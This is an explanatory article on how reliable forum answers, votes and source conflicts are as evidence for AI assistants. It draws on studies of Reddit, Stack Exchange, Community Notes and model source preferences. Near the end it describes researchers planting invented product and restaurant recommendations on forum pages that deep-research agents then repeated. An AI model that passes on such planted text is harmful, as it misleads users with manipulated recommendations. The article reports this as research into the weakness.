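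Only 29 of the 113 Italian threads with misinformation contained a correction. However, Bizzotto and colleagues read only the top-level comments, so they would have missed corrections posted as replies to those comments. Misinformation was less common in the expert-run group (21% of statements) than in the member-run group (32.4%). But across the two groups, moderators' statements contained misinformation almost as often as everyone else's.

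These rates can't be assumed to hold for law or personal finance. A reply about a tenant's deposit can be correct in one state and wrong in another, and advice on a pension contribution may be correct only until the tax year ends. People who ask such questions often don't say where they live. Similarly, 20% of the advice on the defibrillator board lacked the context needed to judge it. Lawyers and accountants would have to grade legal and financial threads separately for each jurisdiction to estimate how often they are right.

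### What kind of question is it?

Forum answers are most often right about settled facts that many people have had reason to learn. Across Farrell's two forums, about 90% of the advice on colds and congestion agreed with medical evidence and about 5% disagreed. On questions like these, p is well above one half, but an assistant seldom needs a forum to answer them.

Forums are most useful for facts that only users know. If a software update stops printers from working, users find out first, and the manufacturer may take days to confirm it. Each user has tried a different machine, so their reports are nearly independent, and a few are enough. If three independent witnesses are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. The same applies to neighbours who have seen that a café has closed. Witnesses are less reliable about causes. Ten people can be right that their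 printers stopped working but wrong to blame the update. Reports also stay online after they stop being true, such as when the manufacturer fixes the bug or the café reopens.

Personal experience is harder to grade. Someone who writes "this drug gave me headaches" may well have had headaches, but the drug may not have caused them, and it may not cause headaches in most people. People whose treatment went smoothly also have less reason to post. If an assistant drops the words "in my case" from a post, it turns a usually accurate report into an unsupported general claim.

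Where a misconception is widespread, a commenter is more likely to be wrong than right, so p in the jury theorem is below one half. In the Italian groups, 60.3% of statements about complementary and alternative medicine contained misinformation, as did 59.3% of those about the causes of an illness. Some of these statements were out of place rather than false, but both rates are more than twice the average. On such subjects, a long thread in full agreement may be worse evidence than a single comment from someone who disagrees.

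A reader can judge a forum answer better by asking how the commenters could know it than by counting how many agree, because people agree about misconceptions as well as settled facts. Someone who lives on the street can know that the café has closed, but taking an antidepressant isn't enough to teach someone how it works.

### New threads and old ones

A new thread may contain the only information available, but few people have had time to check it. In *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how long checking takes on two Stack Exchange sites. They analysed about 11.6 million questions from Stack Overflow and 1.1 million from the mathematics site, and treated the answer with the highest vote score as the best.

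The best answer usually arrived quickly, not long after the first one. The median time was 77 minutes on Stack Overflow and 47 minutes on the mathematics site. The best answer often took much longer to rise to the top, and for 10% of Stack Overflow questions it took more than a year. An assistant that reads a thread a few hours after the question is posted may therefore find the best answer but no votes to identify it.

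The top-voted answer is not necessarily correct. An answer may take the lead late because voters were slow to recognise its quality, or because the software changed. For example, an answer that was second best in 2015 may have become the best by 2018 because a new version of the software made the earlier top answer useless.

Checking may also be getting slower. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, examined all 54,637 questions posted between 2016 and 2025 on a Stack Exchange site about the Ethereum blockchain. The number of questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. Over the decade, the median wait for a first answer rose from 2.3 to 12.8 hours, and the share of questions that were never answered rose from 12% to 31%. The share of answered questions where the asker accepted an answer fell from 60% to 35%.

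An accepted answer satisfied the asker but may not be correct, and Abdelaziz attributes up to 59% of the fall in acceptance to a shift towards newer users. Much of the decline also came before capable AI assistants. But a site that gets a tenth as many questions as it once did probably also has fewer people checking the answers. An assistant that prefers recent threads will often rely on the ones with the fewest readers.

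Old threads don't always get corrected, even though people have had longer to correct them. Jallow and Bugiel describe an answer from January 2013 whose code had three flaws. Nobody had revised it by December 2018, but by July 2020 someone had fixed two of the flaws. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that only 20.5% of the obsolete answers it examined had ever been updated.

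A recent date doesn't guarantee that an answer is up to date either, because 58.4% of those obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when they were posted. People post what they learned years ago. An assistant that sorts by date would remove some stale advice but miss any that was already stale when someone recently posted it.

Freshness matters more when the facts change quickly. A ten-year-old answer about a geometry proof that thousands of people have read is better than one posted this morning. But if a service went down this morning, old threads are useless, and two unchecked comments may be the best evidence available. An assistant can use them and tell the user that there are only two.

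Garetto and colleagues also built a mathematical model of what happens when assistants answer questions on new topics. It has three possible answers, two good and one bad, with quality scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. All three are equally likely to enter at the start. People post answers on the web, a search engine indexes them, and an assistant draws on the index and on its own training. Users then post some of what they find back to the web. At each filtering step, a copy of answer c gets through with probability

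r(c) = (q(c) + C) / sum over all answers i of (q(i) + C)

where q is the quality score and a higher C means less careful filtering. With C = 0, the bad answer gets through 10% of the time and the best one 50%. With C = 1, the figures are 27.5% and 37.5%, so the step hardly separates good from bad.

The researchers compared a world without AI assistants, a world in which people mostly use search engines and check what assistants tell them, and a future in which people mostly use assistants and check very little. Bad answers made up roughly ten times as large a share of reposted material in the future scenario as in the other two. The world with moderate, careful use of AI did better than the one without AI. The difference between the two AI scenarios comes partly from the researchers' assumption that people will check very little. They also chose the numbers by hand, and say the results are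 meaningful only as comparisons.

In a comparison directly relevant to new threads, bad answers were much less likely to outnumber good ones in the first months if the simulated system waited until it had collected more answers. But waiting also left more questions unanswered, often when people most wanted to know.

### Posts written by AI

A forum member who doesn't know the answer can now ask an assistant and paste in its reply. This can make the thread more accurate. Suppose that six of the eleven people in the first example post what the same assistant told them, and that the assistant is right 90% of the time. Those six are a majority, so the majority answer is now right 90% of the time, up from 75%. But the six posts repeat a single judgment, so they are all wrong whenever the assistant is wrong, and fifty more people pasting the same reply would not make the majority any more accurate.

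Early worries were mostly about errors. Garetto and colleagues cite work by Samia Kabir and others in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained incorrect information, which readers overlooked 39% of the time. Those figures are for a much older ChatGPT, and today's models are far better at programming. But better models don't restore independence and may weaken it further, since people have more reason to ask them and less reason to check their answers. Using several assistants helps only partly, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

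An assistant that later retrieves the thread may find its own earlier answer under six usernames and treat it as confirmation. Similarly, in both of the Turin model's scenarios with AI, 60% to 70% of what the language model learned about the new topic had already passed through an AI answer. That figure depends on the same hand-picked numbers, but the loop can occur whenever people repost what an assistant told them and a search engine indexes the result.

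AI-written posts do the most harm on the questions where forums are most useful. An assistant hasn't tried the printer or walked past the café, so its answer is either someone else's report or a guess. If four people paste in AI answers saying the café is open and a fifth writes that it was shut yesterday, the thread seems to have five witnesses, though only the fifth person has been there.

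## Do votes pick out the right answers?

In a thread like that one, neighbours who have also seen the closed café could upvote the fifth reply until it appears above the four wrong ones. But people who have never been near the café can vote too, and they may find four replies that agree more convincing than one that doesn't.

A vote score reflects the approval of people who saw a comment and voted on it. They don't have to say why, so the score combines votes from people who checked the answer with votes from people who found it funny or already agreed with it. The glue comment had eight upvotes, presumably none from people who thought it was good cooking advice. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what Reddit users reward, treats upvotes as a sign of approval, not a guarantee of accuracy. It warns that communities may prefer entertaining comments to informative ones, and comments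 that confirm a consensus to those that challenge it.

*Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) used models to predict how Reddit comments would rank. Emotional tone was the best predictor across communities, and relevance to the discussion also predicted rank well. Posting early was not enough to earn a high score. A relevant comment with the right tone can still be wrong, so the reasons a comment ranks well don't ensure that it is accurate.

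Voters may also reward qualities that are hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, including votes on Stack Overflow answers and prizes for short stories. They then used written criteria to predict each kind of judgment. The criteria explained less of the community votes than of the choices by editors and judges. The gap was smaller for programming and mathematics than for fiction, so votes on technical answers may at least follow standards that people can state.

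The score also doesn't show how many people voted. A comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes. Many comments get no votes beyond the point Reddit gives each one at the start, so a low score often means only that few people saw the comment.

### How early votes lead to more votes

Sites use votes to decide what readers see first. Stack Exchange lists the highest-scoring answers at the top by default. Reddit's default "best" order ranks comments against others at the same level of the thread, favouring those with a high ratio of upvotes to downvotes. A comment that gets an early upvote can therefore move up, reach more readers and collect more votes, while a better comment posted later starts with fewer readers.

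Few people cast those early votes. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 2,000 players of an online game about Reddit scores. About 63% said they voted on Reddit posts, but only 13% said they voted in the section for new posts.

An early favourite may end up with a high score because the early votes helped it or because it was better. Researchers can separate these explanations by rerunning the same contest or by assigning votes at random.

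*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment that offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. One group chose songs without seeing what anyone else had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where people could see download counts only from their own world. Every song's count started at zero.

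Popular songs became more popular in the worlds with visible counts, and a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger when the researchers sorted the songs by downloads instead of placing them at random. Quality still mattered. The songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

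In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, the researchers showed participants false counts that reversed the songs' real popularity order. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. False popularity should be harder to sustain on a forum, because voters can sometimes check whether an answer is correct, while music is a matter of taste.

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave new comments on a social news site a first upvote, a first downvote or no vote. The added upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25%, according to Taylor's summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013). After an added downvote, some users also downvoted the comment while others upvoted it to correct the score. These responses cancelled out, so the added downvote had no overall effect on final scores.

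*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports similar experiments on Reddit, run between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and, after a delay of up to an hour, gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same with new comments under posts that were gaining popularity. The researchers checked the scores four days later and removed the effect of their own votes.

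| Experiment | Items | After a false upvote | After a false downvote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments on a news site | +25% | No overall effect |
| Glenski and Weninger | 93,019 Reddit posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 Reddit comments | No significant change in the average | −37.4% |

One upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. A false upvote did not significantly raise the average score of comments, although tests of the whole distribution showed a shift towards higher scores. A false downvote made a comment 46.6% less likely to reach 2,000.

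Downvotes probably had different effects on the two sites because of which comments readers could see. The first site listed comments by date, so an unfairly downvoted comment kept its place and readers could correct its score. Reddit sorted comments by votes and displayed only the top 200 by default. Glenski and Weninger point out that in a busy thread, one downvote might hide a comment from readers who would have corrected its score.

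An assistant looking for advice will often retrieve a quiet thread with perhaps six replies, where a downvoted reply stays visible. The effect in such threads may therefore be much smaller than the 37.4% drop. These experiments are also more than a decade old, and Reddit has since changed how it displays votes. But wherever a site sorts by score, votes still affect which comments people see, which in turn affects how they vote. Reddit Answers adds to this loop by strongly favouring comments that are already prominent, as Goyal and colleagues found.

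### Position and length

Stack Exchange shows signs of the same loop. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed 23 million votes across 250 of its communities. An answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words best predicted which answer people would vote for. The answerer's reputation, the number of links and the ease of reading were much weaker predictors.

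Voters may have favored whichever answer took up the most space on the page, rather than the most thorough one. When the researchers considered an answer's total word count separately from its share of the page, longer answers did slightly worse. Position and word share also mattered more as the number of answers grew. Voters may give up comparing answers when there are fifteen of them, which is most likely on popular questions. The study was observational, so it can't fully separate an answer's quality from its prominence.

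Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, tried to remove these effects from the scores. For each vote on a Stack Exchange answer, their model estimates

log odds of an upvote = q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D)

where q is the answer's quality, R is how positive the earlier votes were, L is its relative length and D is its position, with 1 at the top. The model learns q and the weights λ, ν and β from the order in which people voted. If β is 1, for example, moving an answer from ninth place to first raises the log odds by 0.4, which multiplies the odds of an upvote by about 1.5 without changing a word.

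The researchers then estimated how people would have voted if position and earlier votes had been equal. The corrected rankings matched quality ratings from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, better than the site's own rankings did. This suggests a site can recover some of the information that early votes distort. However, the estimate, q, is the approval an answer would get under fairer conditions, so if most voters share a misconception, the corrected ranking will still rank answers that repeat it highly.

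Voters who agree with earlier votes aren't always copying them. Mathematics communities showed high conformity, which Liu and colleagues link to users' ability to prove an answer. People who check the same proof should all vote the same way.

### Do better answers get higher scores?

Despite these distortions, scores partly reflect what people prefer. In the *GuessTheKarma* game, players saw pairs of images from the same subreddit, without their scores, and chose the one they liked better. They made 20,674 choices on 400 pairs. Most players chose the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure rose to nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half. A large gap in scores is therefore much better evidence than a small one, at least about which picture people like.

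Expert judgments come closer to a test of correctness. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with degrees in seven fields to compare pairs of answers from r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians. In 65 pairs, humans had written both answers and one had many more upvotes. The experts preferred the higher-voted answer 62.4% of the time on average.

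The results ranged from 80% in history and 76.7% in biology to 50% in physics and 40% in technology. These differences may mean little, because three experts judged only five history pairs, and the technology figure comes from one expert, who chose the higher-voted answer in four of ten pairs. An expert could also prefer an answer because it was clearer or more complete, so 62.4% isn't an accuracy rate. It does suggest that votes on explanations are better than chance, though probably by less than most readers would guess.

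Votes did worse on security, where voters can easily miss the flaw. Fischer and colleagues compared the scores of secure and insecure answers in their Stack Overflow sample and found a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.97). The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones 5, but a few very popular insecure answers probably raised the average, while typical scores were about the same. The votes therefore wouldn't help a developer or an assistant tell secure answers from insecure ones.

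Several things could explain this. A quick fix that switches off a security check works, so voters may approve of it for that reason. Older answers have also had more time to collect votes, and a high score on one may accurately reflect what people thought in 2009.

These results are consistent if votes are informative only about what voters can judge. Most people can tell whether they like a picture, and many can tell whether an explanation makes sense, but few can tell whether a program checks certificates properly. When the top comment is a diagnosis, voters usually can't examine the patient or learn how the illness turned out. The study in which dermatologists rated top Reddit comments had no lower-voted comments for comparison, so it doesn't show how much votes helped.

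### Acceptance, badges and warnings

On Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Burghardt and colleagues found that askers relied even more than voters on an answer's position and how much of the page it filled, even though askers can try the solution on their own problem. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports that in one of its datasets the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time. Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters, compared with 754 for the others.

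People are more likely to vote for an answer once the asker has accepted it, so acceptance and votes are not independent evidence. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes earlier research in which voters switched to the accepted answer from answers that had scored as high or higher. Even so, Burghardt and colleagues found that score and acceptance correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2. They suggest that votes may be the better standard, since voters need some reputation on the site and seem to rely less on appearances.

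Fischer and colleagues found that accepted answers were insecure as often as the answers overall. Of the 536 accepted answers they examined, 239 (45%) were insecure.

A reply such as "I changed that setting and the printer works again" is more useful than a tick because it reports a test. But the asker checks only whether the fix solved the problem they noticed, and may never learn if it also opened a security hole.

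Verified expertise helps people spot flaws that ordinary users can't see, if someone has checked the right qualification. On r/AskDocs, people with a "Physician" tag have sent their credentials to the moderators, according to *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. The tag doesn't show the doctor's specialty or experience.

A reputation score is a poor substitute for a checked qualification, because someone can earn a high score by answering Android questions and know little about encryption. Stack Overflow calls users with at least 20,000 reputation points "trusted users", but about a third of their answers in the security study were insecure, compared with 45% of answers overall. That rate is still too high to justify skipping a check.

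Moderators can remove bad advice or add a warning, but they may not have checked the comments that remain. The two skin forums that Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues studied asked users to report harmful advice, but said that "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported," so a sincere wrong diagnosis can stay up indefinitely.

Warnings from other users are often the most useful part of a thread, but many threads don't have one. In the security study, the largest group of copied insecure code appeared in 32 answers. One answer included its own warning, six had comments about the flaw, and the other 25 had neither. Askers accepted 13 of the 32. An earlier study, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), suggests that warnings had little influence on scores. An assistant that retrieves the code and its score without the comments may miss the only warning.

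### How Community Notes requires agreement

X's Community Notes uses votes differently. Contributors write short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. X displays a note only if it has support from raters who usually disagree with each other, not just from a majority.

The system doesn't ask raters about their politics. It looks at how they rated earlier notes and places people with similar records near each other on a scale. The basic model then predicts each rating as

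rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating, and i(u) adjusts for how generous or strict a rater generally is. The last term is the part of a rating that comes from taking sides. It is large and positive when a note suits the rater's usual side, and negative when it suits the other. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's appeal after allowing for sides. X displays the note if i(n) passes a cut-off.

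Suppose that 90% of raters are in camp A and 10% in camp B. The first note gets support from 95% of camp A but only 15% of camp B. The second gets 75% and 65%. By simple majority, the first note wins with 87% support against 74%. If the camps count equally, the first note averages 55% and the second 70%. The model similarly favors the second note, because it attributes most of the first note's support to side-taking. The real system has more steps, but this is why a large camp can't easily get a note approved alone.

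The rule improves accuracy if the two camps tend to make different mistakes. If each camp judges notes correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of notes and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. They disagree on the remaining 32%, and those notes stay hidden even if they are correct.

This example also shows why some false posts never show a note. The posts that most need correcting are often the ones that divide people, so an accurate note may never win enough support from both sides. Notes also take time, because someone has to write one and enough contributors from each camp have to rate it, and a false post may reach most of its readers before then. An assistant therefore can't treat a post's lack of a note as approval.

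Agreement also measures helpfulness, which is broader than truth. *Supernotes* (2024), a study of how to write notes that more people accept, lists the reasons raters can select. These include "incorrect information", but also good sources, clear writing, neutral language and whether the post needed a note at all. An accurate note can still fail because raters think it argues too much. Both camps can also agree on a false note if they believe the same myth.

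Community Notes get some of their reliability from professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that at least 5% of English-language notes linked to a fact-checking organisation. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. Raters seem to value these sources, or the people who use them may write better notes. Contributors who rely on fact-checkers can't fully replace them. These figures also don't show how many displayed notes are true.

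### Which signals suit which questions

For matters of taste, votes measure roughly what the user wants to know. If someone asks which hiking photos or beginner board games people enjoy, a comment with 900 upvotes deserves more weight than one with 3, though the difference between 14 and 11 is probably noise. An assistant should also say whose taste it is reporting, since members of a board-game forum may enjoy longer games than most families do.

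The best evidence that a practical fix works is a report from someone who tried it on the same model or software version. A second such report from another user is stronger evidence than a few dozen upvotes, because many voters may never have tested the fix. Votes can still help in choosing which fix to try first if it takes little effort and is easy to undo.

Votes deserve little weight when a mistake would be hard to notice, as with encryption, drug combinations or tax. A verified expert in the relevant field is a better guide, and one specific warning should count for more than a high score. An official source is usually better than either the expert or the warning. If the thread contains only popular advice from strangers, the assistant should treat the answer as unconfirmed.

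Scores are also weak evidence about something that happened this morning, because hardly anyone has had time to vote. A photograph of the notice on the café door would settle the question even if the post had a score of 1. When a disputed post on X displays a note, the assistant has good reason to doubt the post and follow the note's source. If there is no note, the assistant still has to check the claim elsewhere.

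## Which posts does an assistant pick, and whom does it believe when sources disagree?

Companies rarely publish how their assistants choose among the comments in a thread, so researchers have to infer this from the answers. Reddit Answers is the easiest assistant to study this way, because its links let anyone open a thread and see which comments the answer left out.

Goyal and colleagues did this for 20 subreddits where people ask for advice on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were small, with a median of 210,000. They took 500 posts from each, all from the year to July 2026. They used a small OpenAI model to condense each post into a short question, because Reddit Answers had refused about three quarters of the posts when they pasted them in whole. They submitted the 10,000 questions three times, about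 five hours apart, and then downloaded every thread listed in the 30,000 answers, which came to 337,690 threads with 14.68 million comments.

### Choosing the threads

The same question often led to different threads in different runs. Two runs listed exactly the same threads in 41.8% of comparisons for questions from the large subreddits and 24.6% for questions from the small ones. When the lists for the large subreddits differed, typically only 26% of the threads that appeared in either list appeared in both.

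Nearly all the variation between answers came from which threads the assistant found. When two runs for the large subreddits found the same threads, the wording of the answers was almost identical 89.6% of the time. When they found different threads, the wording was almost identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. Most pairs of answers still scored as very similar on an automatic measure of meaning. This may mean that different threads often lead to much the same advice, but such measures mostly reflect the topic. An answer saying a café is open can score as very similar to one saying it is closed.

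Reddit Answers was more likely to retrieve posts with higher vote scores. Each question came from a known post, and Reddit Answers retrieved that post for 35.7% of the questions from large subreddits and 42.6% of those from small ones. When a post's score was 2.7 times as high, the odds of retrieval were 24% higher in the large subreddits and 16% higher in the small ones.

A typical answer drew on about seven subreddits, and fewer than a fifth of its threads came from the subreddit where the question was asked. For questions from small subreddits, about two thirds of the threads came from larger ones. The small subreddits included r/auslegal, on Australian law, and r/PersonalFinanceNZ, so this could cause errors in answers about law or money. The audit can't show how often this happens, partly because the condensed questions usually left out the asker's nationality and exact location.

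### Choosing the comments

To study selection within threads, Goyal and colleagues compared each comment that Reddit Answers quoted or listed with others in the same thread. That way, a thread's topic and popularity couldn't distort the results. In simplified form, their model is

log odds of selection = a(t) + b₁ × score rank + b₂ × top-level + b₃ × length + …

where a(t) is a constant for thread t, score rank is the share of the thread that a comment outscored, and "top-level" means that the comment replies directly to the post. Each weight b shows how strongly a feature goes with selection when the others stay the same.

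Score rank had the largest weight of the features that vary by degree. An increase of one standard deviation in score rank multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 5% chance of selection to about 13%. The median selected comment was at the 91st percentile of its thread by score, compared with the 45th for comments that weren't selected.

| Feature of the comment | Odds of selection multiplied by |
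| --- | --- |
| Score rank, one standard deviation higher | 2.88 |
| Contains an external link | 2.25 |
| Replies directly to the post | 1.97 |
| Length, one standard deviation greater | 1.79 |
| Formal wording, one standard deviation more | 1.49 |
| Wording of personal experience, one standard deviation more | 0.79 |
| Flagged by Reddit as controversial | 0.74 |
| Time since the post, one standard deviation later | 0.73 |
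| Written by the person who asked | 0.55 |
| Pinned to the top of the thread | 0.05 |
| Marked as an official moderator comment | 0.01 |

These figures could arise even if the system doesn't read the vote score. It may simply select comments that answer the question directly, which tend to be longer, more popular and at the top level. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with top-level comments only. The effect of score barely changed (2.86), while the effect of links fell to 1.59.

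Relying on popular comments improves accuracy only as far as votes reflect it. Votes help somewhat with general explanations, but they did not help with the security flaws in Stack Overflow code. The system also excludes most comments that readers rejected. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the comments in the threads but only 0.53% of those selected. Many of the excluded comments were presumably spam or abuse, but the system would also exclude an unpopular correction.

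### What happens to corrections

A correction usually appears as a reply to the comment that made the mistake. Replies to other comments made up 47% of the comments in the threads but only 8% of those selected. Corrections also come after the mistake, and the system tends to select early comments. The median selected comment appeared 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest.

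Suppose a forum user answers a question about a frozen laptop within an hour, and the suggested fix gets 300 upvotes. The next day, a reply warns that the fix deletes saved passwords, and it gets 12 upvotes. The fix was posted earlier and has more upvotes, so an assistant is more likely to choose it than the warning.

The same problem affects confirmations from the person who asked the question. That person's comments had about half the usual odds of selection, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among top-level comments alone. The system therefore probably has no rule against askers and selects their comments less often because most appear further down the thread. But a confirmation such as "That worked, thanks" is nearly always a reply, so the answer may still leave out the best evidence in the thread.

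Reddit Answers almost never used official moderator comments. Many of these are routine reminders of the rules, which an answer can safely leave out. But moderators also use them to warn that advice is dangerous or out of date, and a system that skips them all will miss those warnings.

The system also tended to choose formal instructions over personal experience, such as "I changed that setting and mine works again", and its rewriting removed most of the remaining first-person wording. For practical fixes, it should favour first-hand reports, which are better evidence.

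The audit may overstate how often corrections are lost. If a warning led the model to drop the bad advice, neither comment would appear in the answer, and Goyal and colleagues would count both as passed over because they could see only the sources that the system displayed.

They also didn't measure whether the answers were correct. They came closest when they used two automatic checkers to test whether the underlying comments supported 2,000 claims. One checker found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, the other found 11.0%, and both flagged the same 8.7%. Finding out whether Reddit Answers picks the more accurate comments would require experts to grade both the selected and the rejected comments from the same threads.

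### A public registry against a stranger

An assistant that searches the whole web may find a forum thread and an official page that give incompatible answers to the same question, which is called a source conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading guide for such cases. A good answer identifies the conflicting sources, tells the user which position each supports, and gives a reason for its choice. For example, the assistant might trust a drug regulator's approval letter over a blog post written before the decision. An answer fails if it sounds unsure about something well established because one poor source disagreed.

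Conflicts between real sources make it hard to see how much the source matters, because a model's training may already favor one answer or one newspaper. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided both problems by inventing the facts and the sources. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and events, and the tables in each pair differed in one detail. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's birth date as October 15, 1986, and the other gave it as August 14, 1987.

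The researchers first asked 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to choose between the two dates with no sources named. They then attributed each table to an invented source, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" or a username made of two random words and four digits, and asked again. The effect of the sources on answer A is

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

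Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when the registry supports that date and a social media user supports the other. The model then favors the registry by 15 percentage points. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because many models tend to choose a table by its position, some favoring the first and others the second.

All 13 models favoured a claim with any named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. When the researchers presented the circulation figures as article numbers instead, the preference disappeared, so the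 models weren't just picking the larger number.

The best source depends on the question, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. They mention a classic 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. Trusting a registry over a stranger is sensible for someone's date of birth, but a fixed ranking of sources would give the wrong answer about a software fault that users have noticed and the company hasn't yet admitted.

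The preference can also be weak. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, was affected far more by whether a table had a source than by which source it was. A government source gained 29.6 points against a table with no source, but only 3.4 points against a social media user.

Most of the models seldom declined to answer, although no table contained enough information to settle the conflict. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and named the sources, seven models gave that option an average probability of less than 4%, two were near 10%, and the other four were between 40% and 56%. Naming the sources raised Qwen2.5-72B's average from 29.8% to 40.2% but lowered Gemma-3-27B's from 20.0% to 9.5%.

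### Two witnesses, or one witness twice?

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether repeating an answer could outweigh the authority of a source that contradicted it. A government source gave one answer and social media gave the other, but this time the social media answer came from two users, appeared in two copies of the same table, or both.

| How the social media claim appeared | Users | Copies | Average change in preference, compared with one user and one copy |
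| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |

When the table appeared twice, all the models switched to the social media answer, even if both copies came from the same user. When it appeared once but was attributed to two users, they still preferred the government's answer. The models responded mainly to the repeated text, and hardly at all to how many users it was attributed to.

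A simple calculation shows what the extra user should have been worth. Suppose that the registry is right 95% of the time and each user 80% of the time, that they make mistakes independently, and that only two dates are possible. If one user disagrees with the registry, the chance that the registry is right is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

If a second user independently agrees with the first, it falls to

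(0.95 × 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

If the first user posts the same thing again, it stays at 83%. A careful reader would therefore react strongly to a second user but ignore a second copy of the text. The models reacted about equally to a second copy whether it came from the same user or a different one. When the text appeared only once, they made little use of the second user.

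This is a particular problem for forum content, where copied answers are common. Software can delete exact duplicates before they reach the model, but forum copies usually vary in wording, and deleting everything similar would also remove answers from people who agree independently. The experiment used exact copies, so it doesn't show how strongly paraphrases affect a model.

Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore "simple repetition" helped, but of the 13 models, only the largest Llama fully returned to its original ranking. Further training on the problem worked better in the one small model the researchers tried.

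Today's assistants may handle repetition better. The models in this study have 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and come from families released in 2024 and early 2025. They had to choose an answer without first reasoning through the conflict.

### "Treated almost the same"

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers who studied deep-research agents, said of a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website, "They are treated almost the same by the LLMs." That seems to contradict a ranking with government sources at the top.

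In the Cornell experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues added text to forum pages and measured whether it reached the report. They didn't place the same claim on a government page for comparison. The text recommended invented products and places, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. No other source would contradict it, since people don't usually write pages saying that a restaurant doesn't exist. A model can therefore rank government sources above Reddit and still include the restaurant.

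Their open agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write the reports, and received only short snippets in the main tests. Even so, their results varied by topic, with the agents often recommending an invented roadside-assistance company but mostly leaving out an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model was more sceptical of an unknown coin. If so, the plausibility of a claim affected what the model wrote, even if the source had little effect.

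Zhang's co-author Hal Triedman told 404 Media that text can be especially convincing to a model when it closely resembles the user's question. Wan, Wallace and Klein found something similar in an older study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 a disputed yes-or-no question and two web passages with opposite answers, then edited the passages to see what made a model side with one. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made a passage substantially more convincing. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had little effect or even made it less convincing.

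Those models are now obsolete, and Wan and colleagues didn't show them web addresses, so the models couldn't have favoured a reliable site by name. But if newer models still respond to close matches, forum threads have an advantage over official pages. A thread's title is often the user's question in almost the same words, while an official page may answer it under a heading customers wouldn't use.

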